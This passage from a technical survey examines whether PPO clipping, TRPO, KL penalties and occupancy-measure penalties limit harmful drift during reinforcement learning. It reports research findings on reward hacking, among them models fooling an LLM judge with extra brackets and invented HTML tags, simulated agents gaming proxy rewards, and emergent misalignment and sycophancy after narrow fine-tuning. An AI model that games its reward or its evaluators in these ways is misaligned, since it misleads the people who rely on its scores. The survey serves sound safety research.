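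However, Yao and colleagues report training with δ = 12.5. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so by the printed formula the weight never falls below 0.92 and the gradient never reverses. Unless their code defines the setting differently, the experiments did not test the reversal that motivates the method. DRPO matched or exceeded the best competing accuracy in all six training settings. Training without any limit also did well in some settings, but accuracy fell in three, including a drop from 0.25 to 0.17 on the smallest Qwen model.

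### What each method limits

| Method | Quantity limited | Where the limit applies | How firm it is | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL early stopping | KL divergence | average over the batch | ends the update but keeps any overshoot | reward, ratios |
| ESPO | distance of the ratio from 1 | average over the batch | ends the update but keeps any overshoot | reward, ratios |
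| PPO with rollback | ratio of the sampled action | each sampled state | soft pull | reward, ratios |
| Truly PPO | KL divergence | each sampled state | soft pull | reward, KL divergence |
| TRPO | KL divergence | average over the batch | hard, because it rejects steps | reward, ratios, KL divergence |
| Projection layers | KL, Wasserstein or Frobenius distance | each sampled state | hard for the projected policy, soft for the network | reward, whether the limits held |
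| TROLL | KL divergence | each token's context in the batch | hard for the projected policy, soft for the model | math and code scores, stability |
| Ratio-variance regularization | squared distance of the ratio from 1 | average over sampled tokens | soft penalty | math scores |
| BandPO | probability of the sampled token | each sampled token | removes the gradient only | math scores, clipping rates, entropy |
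| DRPO | probability of the sampled token | each sampled token | soft penalty | math scores, stability |

All ten methods enforce their limits using states from the batch, so they would almost certainly miss a change like the one in the earlier example, where a model stops refusing in a one-in-a-million context.

Four of the methods control only an average. The others treat each sampled state or token separately, but none of them guarantees that the updated network stays within the limit. Only TRPO rejects a policy for exceeding its limit, and that limit is an average. A program could enforce a limit in every sampled state by measuring the KL divergence in each one after the update and restoring the old policy if any value were too high.

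None of the limits applies to outcomes, and none of the experiments tested whether a stricter limit leads to fewer injuries, deleted files or harmful answers.

### What stricter limits cost

Most of the methods for robots add little computation. Wang and colleagues report that all their PPO variants, including rollback and Truly PPO, took about 24 minutes to train for a million time steps. TRPO's second-order calculation is harder to scale to large networks, and Wang and colleagues suspect it becomes inaccurate when a robot has many motors.

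Language models have much larger distributions to compare, and with Qwen3's vocabulary TROLL would have to store and project 151,936 values per token. It instead keeps only the most likely tokens, since 5 to 10 of them usually hold more than 99.99% of the probability, and it projects only where the limit is broken. Despite the extra computation, TROLL learned faster than clipping in wall-clock time. If the limit is meant as a caution, leaving out unlikely tokens has a drawback, because a rare harmful token may be among them. BandPO's KL version has to solve an equation numerically for each token, though a precomputed table could supply the answers. DRPO needs only the sampled token's old and new probabilities.

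Stricter limits did not generally slow learning in Wang and colleagues' robot experiments. The table shows how many thousands of time steps each method needed to reach a reward of 5,000 on Humanoid or 3,000 on the other robots.

| | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 267 | 454 | 148 | 7,241 |
| PPO with rollback | 240 | 337 | 152 | 5,059 |
| Truly PPO | 166 | 244 | 133 | 5,920 |
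| TRPO | 185 | 350 | not reached | 6,498 |

TRPO reached the reward threshold on Humanoid sooner than PPO, but late in training it averaged a reward of 4,254, compared with 6,621 for PPO. In Sun and colleagues' tests on three harder humanoid tasks, TRPO failed to learn at all.

These results come from limits that researchers chose because they gave good rewards. A cautious designer might want a tighter limit, and BandPO's results give a rough idea of how that would affect performance. Reducing its radius from 0.05 to 0.03 lowered the average math score from 22.0 to 20.4 on the 3-billion-parameter model and from 51.4 to 50.1 on a 7-billion-parameter model. On the larger model, however, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 67.1% to 69.4%. Even with the tighter radius, the probability of a token that the old policy produced once in 10,000 times can rise to about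 3% before the token loses its gradient.

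## Drift over many updates

Early stopping, projection and the other stricter methods limit each update separately, and each update starts where the previous one ended. Even a perfectly enforced limit on every update therefore does not limit the total change over a training run.

### How small steps accumulate

Suppose a robot draws its motor commands from a bell curve with a fixed standard deviation σ. If an update moves the center by a distance s, the KL divergence between the old and new curves is s²/(2σ²). An update with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats therefore moves the center by about 0.14σ, and the total variation (TV) distance between the two curves is less than 0.06.

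After 100 such updates in the same direction, the center has moved 14.14σ. The KL divergence from the starting policy is then 14.14²/2, or 100 nats. The KL divergences of the individual updates add up to only 1 nat, because KL divergence grows with the square of distance. The starting and current curves hardly overlap, so the robot almost never gives a command that it would have given at the start. If each update goes in a random direction, most of the movement cancels out and the expected KL divergence from the starting policy is about 1 nat.

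Real training falls between these cases. The middle column below assumes an average cosine of 0.1 between pairs of updates, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

| Updates of 0.01 nats each | Total KL, same direction | Total KL, slightly aligned | Total KL, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10.9 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,009 | 10 |

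Over a long run, if updates even slightly favor the same direction, their shared movement outweighs the random movement. Training on a reward tends to align updates in this way because the same kinds of change keep increasing the reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained language models using PPO with no penalty on total drift. The KL divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as it does when every update goes in the same direction.

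Limits on the probability ratio compound too. Even if no action's ratio exceeded 1.2 in any update, a policy that takes a harmful action once in 1,000 decisions could take it in nearly half of its decisions after 34 updates.

### Which policy to measure from

PPO uses the old policy both to correct for the fact that a different policy chose the sampled actions and to measure how far the new policy has moved. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2022), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, argue that only the correction needs the behavior policy, which is the one that chose the actions. The limit on how far the new policy moves can be measured from any recent policy, which they call the *proximal policy*.

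Against the usual argument that old data predict only nearby policies, Hilton and colleagues write that "the behavior policy is irrelevant to the justification" and that what matters is how fast the policy changes. Their *decoupled* objective separates the two purposes:

(proximal probability / behavior probability) × min( r × A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε) × A ).

Here r is the new probability divided by the proximal one. The experiments used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. Each batch was held back for a fixed number of rounds before training. Ordinary PPO got worse with even slightly old data, whether it used the behavior policy or a recent policy for both purposes. The decoupled version lost little performance until the data were about eight rounds old, or more than 500,000 time steps.

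Qi and colleagues' training collapsed when they measured distance from recomputed probabilities instead of from the behavior policy. This is compatible with Hilton and colleagues' result because the gap between the two policies had a different cause. Hilton and colleagues used an older version of the network as the behavior policy, whereas the gap in Qi and colleagues' experiments came from a mismatch between the generating and training programs, which a limit measured from recomputed probabilities ignores.

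The general claims conflict, and each goes beyond its evidence. The behavior policy is clearly relevant when two programs disagree, but Qi and colleagues did not show that a limit must use it when the data are merely old. One of Hilton and colleagues' own results favors using it, because measuring from the behavior policy made training more stable when the data were very old.

It hardly matters for total drift which recent policy the clipping limit is measured from. Both candidates move along with training, so a limit measured from either one restricts how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can drift over many updates.

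### A penalty on total drift

To limit total change, a program has to compare the policy with something that stays put. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward and maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The reference policy is often the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that programs often spread the penalty over the tokens of a response. The penalty for each token is β times the natural logarithm of its current probability divided by its reference probability, so it is 0.69β for a token that has become twice as likely.

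A KL penalty with coefficient β can limit how far a policy moves from a reference policy in total, however many updates training takes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy can gain at most 1 in reward over the reference. So if it does at least as well as the reference on the penalized objective, its KL divergence from the reference, averaged over prompts, is at most 1/β.

For each prompt, the best policy under this objective gives every response a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(reward/β). Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response once in 10,000 times, and this response gets a reward of 1 while all others get 0.

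| β | Limit on KL from the reference | Best policy's probability for the response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 nats | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 10 nats | 69% |
| 0.05 | 20 nats | over 99.99% |

The penalty therefore restrains behavior only if β is large enough relative to the rewards, and halving β can turn a rare response into a common one.

Unlike clipping, the penalty pulls the policy back, always toward the same reference. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares the two in a simplified model of training with very small steps. To a first approximation, clipping does not change the course of training in this model. The penalty moves the log-odds of a wrong answer toward their reference value, at a rate proportional to β and to the remaining gap.

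Early programs could also adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* traces this controller to code from 2019. The controller calculates the percentage by which the divergence is above or below the target, caps it at 20% in either direction, and changes β in proportion. This comes close to a budget for total drift, but the widely used TRL library has since removed its version, and open-instruct uses a fixed β of 0.05.

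The penalty averages over what the current policy does, so dropping a behavior adds little to it. Suppose the reference policy asks for confirmation before one in six file deletions, and the new policy never asks but is otherwise the same. The KL divergence is −ln(5/6), or 0.18 nats, so at β = 0.1 the penalty reduces the reward by only 0.018.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that this can also damage learning. In their example, the starting model gives an optimal response with probability at least 1/6. Plain policy-gradient training still drives that probability close to zero while the average reward rises, then stalls for exponentially many steps. This happens even with exact gradients and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy can get close to the best reward only if the penalty is weak, but a weak penalty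 pulls the policy back strongly only after the optimal responses have almost disappeared.

*ARMOR* (2026) reports a similar failure in practice. The experiment resumed training from the best model so far, at the point where further training would make it worse, and penalized distance from that model. The penalty did not keep training stable while letting the model improve, because the policy dropped useful ways of reasoning while incurring little penalty. With an extreme penalty coefficient (β = 1.0), the penalty held back good and bad changes alike.

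### Overoptimization

In training from human feedback, the *reward model*, which predicts people's preferences, becomes less reliable as the policy drifts away from the responses the reward model learned from. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022 by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, trained policies against the smaller models, and then scored those policies with the gold model.

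The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

gold score = d × (a − b × ln d),

where larger reward models had a smaller b. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and after that more training makes the policy worse by the gold standard.

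A KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence, so it acted like stopping training early. It also widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend on their settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also reports that PPO's own limit on each update makes the policy drift from its starting point much more slowly, and that this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. The paper does not explain why. This is the most encouraging evidence for treating clipping as a safeguard, but the policies still went past the peak in true reward.

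Later work found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' formula to these methods. The formula's error in predicting how often the policy's answers won comparisons was half that of a quadratic curve.

The most recent result connects the acceptable drift to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the true gain is at most

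σ × √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) ).

K is the KL divergence from the reference policy, M is the number of preference comparisons, p is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further drift cannot raise this ceiling but still allows the policy to exploit errors in the reward model.

With 300,000 comparisons and p set to 1, its most generous value, the logarithm is about 13.3 nats. If the divergence grew as in the example of the robot whose updates all go in the same direction, it would reach this limit in about 36 updates. Ten times as much data would raise the limit by only 2.3 nats. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the predicted growth closely matched the measured gains. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses,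 and a direct reweighting of the reference policy. They did not test PPO.

### Reasoning training often drops the penalty

When a model trains on math or code, a program can often check the answer, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) says that recent work with program-checked rewards has generally removed the KL penalty, citing GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples and Kimi as an exception.

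Other model reports fit this description and give practical reasons. In *Magistral* (2025), Mistral acknowledges that the penalty helps keep a model close to its starting point. It removed the penalty anyway, because the policy "diverges substantially regardless" under GRPO and keeping a copy of the reference model was not worth the computation. *UloRL* (2025) dropped it too, following DAPO. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) was trained without the penalty because its two graphics processors did not have enough memory for a reference model.

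Dropping the penalty is common in reasoning training but far from universal. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) still penalizes divergence from the frozen starting model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the penalty's strength by subject and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. The decision usually depends on scores, memory and compute.

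Ackermann and colleagues show when dropping it is dangerous. They trained two small Qwen models on grade-school math, using either a program or another language model to judge the answers. The judge saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of test problems that the trained models actually solved.

| | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
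|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When a program checked the answers, the penalty lowered accuracy or made little difference. When a judge scored them and there was no penalty, the larger model lost nearly all of its ability to solve the problems. In these runs, models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Adding the penalty prevented the worst of this.

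Gradient regularization did best in every column. It penalizes the size of the policy gradient, which steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward, and does not measure distance from a reference policy. It therefore defends against reward hacking without relying on staying close to the starting model, and in these tests it worked better than methods that do.

*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that math training collapsed at high learning rates. A penalty for drifting from the starting model did not consistently prevent the collapse, but replaying earlier data did. At the same learning rate, the penalty also led to smaller gains and more forgetting than replay.

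A penalty on distance from a recent policy can still matter for stability. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end, unless it included a penalty on distance from the policy that had generated the data. Like clipping, this penalty limits how fast the policy changes but does not limit total drift.

### Moving the reference

Some developers keep the penalty but move the reference policy during training. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the penalty came to dominate the training objective as the policy moved away from the reference, and the policy changed less and less. The developers therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also refreshes the reference periodically, so that it follows progress "without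 allowing a single large drift".

Small drifts can still add up over many updates. Huang and colleagues derive the total drift for the case where training finds the best policy before every reset. After t resets, the policy is proportional to the starting policy times e^(t × reward/β), which is the best policy under a single penalty of strength β/t.

If the starting policy gives a response once in 10,000 times and the penalty is very strong (β = 10), the response's probability can rise only to about 1.1 in 10,000 before the first reset. Each stage between resets moves the policy by at most about 0.0013 nats, but after 140 stages the policy gives this response 99% of the time.

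According to Huang and colleagues, resets let the policy reach the best reward even with a strong penalty, which keeps each stage easy to solve. They prove that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with resets avoid the collapse in their earlier example. They place the training of the Kimi models in the same family, and Yao and colleagues describe Kimi k1.5 and k2.5 as using "online policy mirror descent", the method that Huang and colleagues' analysis builds on. Kimi's regularization is therefore an exception to the trend of dropping the penalty, but it does not tie the policy permanently to the starting model.

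Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, updated the reference model during Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. A *hard update* copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. A *soft update* mixes a share α of the policy's parameters into the reference at every step. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate was 18.2% with a fixed reference, 27.7% with hard updates and 27.3% with soft updates.

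However, a reference that follows the new model too closely can make results worse. On a summarization task with α = 0.8, ordinary DPO won 75% of comparisons and the version with a moving reference won 19%. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) found a related problem in image generation. When the reference followed the new model quickly, training was faster, but the KL divergence became large and unstable, which usually accompanied severe reward hacking.

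Ackermann and colleagues also tested resets on summarization. With resets, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate in comparisons rose from 62% to 78%, while the larger of two Qwen models stayed at 82%. Weakening a fixed penalty did not work as well as resets, even though both have the same best policy in theory. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the long stages between resets, during which the policy settles where the reward model is more accurate. On a broader set of instructions, resets did about as well as a fixed penalty for two models and worse for the largest.

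Gorbatovski and colleagues write that moving away from the starting model is "not inherently bad" if the scores improve. This is reasonable when the scores capture everything that matters. If the reason for staying close to the starting model is caution, however, every reset replaces a familiar reference model with one that people have observed less.

### How much safety the penalty provides

The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* illustrates its argument with a wish-granting machine. Asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building, the machine blows up the building and throws her body clear. The author hopes that small updates make such solutions less likely, "unless the model has successfully executed similar strategies in the past".

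Clipping limits each update, but drift can still accumulate over many updates. If a slightly odd strategy earns a high reward, the next update starts from a policy that uses it more often, and clipping limits change relative to that policy. A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy would still apply, however common the strategy became. Most of the methods in the post's history compare the policy with a recent version of itself, so they don't provide the protection described in the post's title. GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model does, but reasoning training often leaves it out.

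With a fixed reference, the KL penalty resembles *quantilization*, a proposal from AI safety research to choose at random from the best fraction q of the actions a trusted policy might take. No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as under the trusted policy. Similarly, at the exact optimum for a KL penalty with β = 0.1 and rewards from 0 to 1, no response can be more than about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference. This limit is loose, and a trained network only approximates the optimum.

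The person who replied to the post doubts that the penalty restrains a model's long-term plans. Ackermann and colleagues' judge experiment doesn't settle this, because the brackets and tags were the kind of odd text that this person agrees a penalty discourages. A fluent form of cheating could incur a much smaller penalty. If the reference policy would adopt a certain plan in one response out of 1,000, a policy that always adopts it and otherwise writes the same way has a KL divergence from the reference of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, for the whole response. Over 8,000 tokens, that is less than 0.001 nats per token. With β = 0.1, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.69, which may be enough to deter the plan, but with β = 0.01 it lowers the reward by only 0.07. The penalty depends on how rarely the reference policy would adopt the plan, not on whether the plan is dangerous.

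## When a small measured change is a large change in behavior

Clipping and KL penalties compare action probabilities, but people care about what the actions lead to. The effects of a slight change in these probabilities can build up over many steps until the policy visits different states.

Suppose the delivery robot works in a long corridor. At each step it has a 1% chance of turning into the hospital ward, which it cannot leave, and an update raises that chance to 2%. In the corridor, the total variation (TV) between the two policies is only 0.01 and the KL divergence is about 0.003 nats. But at γ = 0.99, the share of discounted time the robot spends in the ward rises from about half to two-thirds. Clipping would remove the gradient for turning once the chance passed 1.2%, but four updates of that size would double the original chance.

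### Limits on the states a policy visits

The corridor simplifies an example by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) in *Correlated Proxies*. If the chance of turning is 1−γ before the update and twice that afterwards, the change in action probabilities approaches zero as γ approaches 1, but the shift from a half to two-thirds remains. They use this to prove that no penalty on action probabilities, from a family that includes TV and KL divergence, can rule out reward hacking in every environment. For each such penalty, there is an environment where a policy beats the reference policy on the penalized objective but earns less true reward.

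Their blood-glucose simulation shows the same effect. The training reward includes the cost of insulin, so the policy learns to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy. The doses look similar, but under the learned policy the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore limit change in the *occupancy measure*, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. They assume that the *proxy reward* used in training has a correlation of r with the true reward in the situations the reference policy encounters. Their main theorem is

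true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √( (1−r²) × χ² ) ].

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. The χ² divergence is the average ratio of the new policy's occupancy to the reference policy's, minus 1, where the average is taken over what the new policy does. It rises much faster than KL divergence when the new policy spends more time in situations that the reference policy rarely reached.

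With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the proxy reward has to rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true gain. The proxy reward can rise by at most 1 standard deviation at that χ², so the largest gain the theorem can guarantee is 0.5. With r = 0.5 and the same χ², the threshold is 0.87 and the largest guaranteed gain is 0.27. The theorem also requires the new policy to do only things the reference policy sometimes does. In some environments, a better policy exists but the bound cannot be used to show that any policy is an improvement.

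Occupancy can't be calculated directly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. They estimate the occupancy ratio from its output, then use PPO to train the new policy on the proxy reward minus a penalty based on that ratio.

They compared the penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulation, self-driving cars earn reward for high average speed, and without a penalty they learn to block on-ramps to keep the highway flowing freely. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy reward leaves out the political cost of lockdowns. In a small gridworld, a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato plant look watered. The table gives the true reward (higher is better) for these three environments and the glucose simulation.

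| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
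| χ² penalty on states visited | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |

The glucose results support the theory best. Penalties on actions left patients slightly worse off than the reference policy did, while penalties on occupancy reduced the loss by about a third. In traffic, occupancy penalties had only a small advantage, and a χ² penalty on states alone did much worse than either action penalty. The figures use the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward, which a designer usually can't observe.

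For a language model that writes a single response, replacing a KL penalty on actions with one on occupancy makes no difference. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the sum of the KL divergences at each token. This equality no longer holds when the model uses tools or talks with a person, because the replies it receives are partly random. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ as developers train more such agents.

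The fifth environment was language-model training, with a large reward model standing in for the true reward. Training with the χ² penalty scored 16.94 and training with the KL penalty scored 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 for training without a penalty. The difference between the two penalties' scores is smaller than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty.

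### When no penalty weight works

Any penalty on distance also discourages good changes. Suppose a safe policy earns an observed reward of 10, the intended policy earns 12 at a distance of 1 from the safe policy, and a reward-hacking policy earns 50 at a distance of 2. No penalty makes the intended policy score highest, because the penalty per unit of distance would have to be less than 2 for it to beat the safe policy and more than 38 for it to beat the hacking policy.

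In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) checked how often this happens in four gridworlds. In one of them, Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should collect diamonds, but a switch makes rocks give ten times as much reward. For each of ten training runs, they took a safe policy, a reward-hacking policy and an "oracle" trained on the true reward, and looked for a penalty weight that would rank the oracle above the other two. The table shows the share of runs where such a weight existed.

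| Action choice and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Mostly greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The test measures distances between occupancy measures, so it challenges Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy, not penalties on action probabilities. It is also stricter than their theorem, which concerns improvement over the reference policy, because it requires the penalty to favor the best policy. Training with a penalty might also find a fourth policy that is better than the safe one and doesn't hack. Still, the results show that distance from a safe policy often fails to distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones.

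Opryshko and colleagues propose judging updates by their predicted results. When the agent has a new experience, their method trains two temporary copies of it for a number of steps, one with the experience and one without. It scores both copies with the agent's current estimate of future reward, and discards the experience if learning from it lowers the score. Across the four gridworlds and three simulated robots, the method performed about as well as the oracle, even though the method had no access to the true reward. It needs initial data that are free of reward hacking, and it fails if the agent's estimate already favors the hack. On the robots, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

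In one of their ablations, comparing the policy before and after a single gradient step did not reliably prevent reward hacking. The method worked only when it compared the current policy with the policy many steps later. One step hardly changes the policy, and by the time behavior does change, the agent's value estimates already favor the hack, so making steps smaller doesn't make them easier to check.

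### High measured reward at almost no KL divergence

A policy can also earn a very high measured reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays close to zero. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for rewards with *heavy-tailed* errors. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, so extreme errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

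The proof works by raising the chance that a response scores above some high value t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score, however large t is. In the table, c is 10. The reference policy's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³ for the heavy tail and e^(−t) for the light tail.

| Score t | New chance of exceeding t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
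| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the score distribution has a heavy tail, the KL divergence shrinks toward zero while the average score stays at least 10 points higher. With a light tail, the KL divergence stays near 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light tails, a small KL divergence always means a small change in the average score.

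If true quality is light-tailed and only the error is heavy-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy has almost the same average quality, so the extra reward brings no real benefit. In the table's last row, the policy behaves differently in only one response in 100,000. The "catastrophe" is mainly that training achieves nothing, although a rare response with an extreme score could also be harmful.

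Kwa and colleagues point out that KL divergence between occupancy measures has the same weakness. The χ² divergence is harder to exploit because it depends on the new probability squared, divided by the old probability. In the last row, the χ² divergence is about 100 million. If the reward has finite variance under the old policy, as it does in this example, the average reward can rise by at most the reward's standard deviation under that policy times the square root of χ².

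To test how likely this is in practice, Kwa and colleagues sampled thousands of texts and scored them with two open reward models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that would get unusually high scores from one of the models. If 1% of responses used the best sequence they found, the average score would rise by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats.

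They also doubt that training would usually settle on one of these low-KL policies, which are only one of many kinds of policy that score well. The problem cannot arise when the reward is bounded, as it is when a program marks answers right or wrong.

In Kwa and colleagues' theory, if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes true quality rise without bound. But Gao and colleagues found that true reward eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors and quality are not independent, since the features that fool a reward model also make responses worse.

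### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

A measurement on training data can miss changes in behavior on other data. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. On those levels, a policy that seeks the coin and a policy that runs right can take exactly the same actions, so the KL divergence between them is zero. If the designer moves the coin to the left, the first policy runs left and the second still runs right.

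*Emergent misalignment* is a more worrying version of this problem in language models. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, reproduced the effect by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice.

According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's internal activations in similar directions on training prompts and unrelated test prompts. This resembles the shared-parameter problem in PPO, where a step taken for one state also changes the policy in others.

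Azarbal and colleagues report alignment scores from a judge model but no KL divergences, so their experiment does not show whether a small change on the medical prompts was enough to cause the broad misbehavior. They also trained the model to imitate given answers (supervised fine-tuning), which does not involve PPO clipping.

They mainly wanted to find out how to keep such training narrow. The model was supposed to learn the bad medical advice but stay well behaved elsewhere. The bad advice stood in for behavior that is useful in one setting and dangerous in others. They limited themselves to about 300 examples of good general behavior and compared seven ways of using them.

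Mixing the examples into the training data did not help and slightly lowered general alignment. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned the medical task less well. A KL penalty for moving away from the original model *on the good examples* did better, as did DPO, but both still involved a trade-off between learning the task and staying aligned. Training longer with the KL penalty eased this trade-off.

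This penalty applies to prompts separate from the training prompts. It leaves the model free to learn the task, but it protects only behavior on prompts similar to those separate ones. The usual penalty applies to the training prompts themselves, so it resists the change that the designer wants and may miss unwanted changes elsewhere.

In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. Whenever a user in the training data proposed an answer, the answer was correct and the assistant confirmed it. The model got better at math, but it also became more willing to confirm wrong answers, including ones about capital cities and medicine. Only examples of the assistant correcting mistakes about divisors could stop it from confirming wrong divisors; similar examples about capitals could not.

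The KL penalty again looked promising, although the best result came from removing the part of each gradient that would affect the alignment examples. Each method's results varied widely across its six training runs.

### Forgetting, where KL divergence works well

The strongest evidence that KL divergence tracks something people care about comes from research on forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, science questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty. They then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning forgot much less. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

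To find out why, they trained many small image classifiers and looked for a quantity that predicted forgetting under both kinds of training. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured only on the new task.

| Measure of change | Share of variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged under the starting model | 96% |
| KL divergence, averaged under the trained model | 93% |
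| TV | 80% |
| Internal activations | 52% to 55% |
| Network parameters | 34% to 58% |

The direction of the KL divergence matters when a model drops a behavior. In the earlier file-deletion example, the policy that stopped asking for confirmation had a KL divergence of only 0.18 nats when averaged under the new policy, as in the usual penalty. If that policy still asks one time in a million, the divergence averaged under the reference policy is 1.85 nats. In the classifier experiment, though, both directions predicted forgetting well.

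Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether KL divergence merely accompanies forgetting. For the classifiers, they calculated which correct labels would require the smallest KL divergence, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to training on the model's own responses, which reweights things the model already does. A method that trained only on the model's own correct responses behaved like GRPO, while a method that used wrong answers from another model behaved like supervised fine-tuning. For rewards of 0 or 1, they prove under simplifying conditions that policy-gradient training ends at whichever of the best-scoring policies has the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy.

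In the language-model experiments, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation, a lower figure that the researchers attribute to noisier measurements. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), from the same period, found a weaker link. The correlation between KL divergence and the drop in performance on other tasks was 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, so a straight-line fit explains only 27% of the variation. A larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

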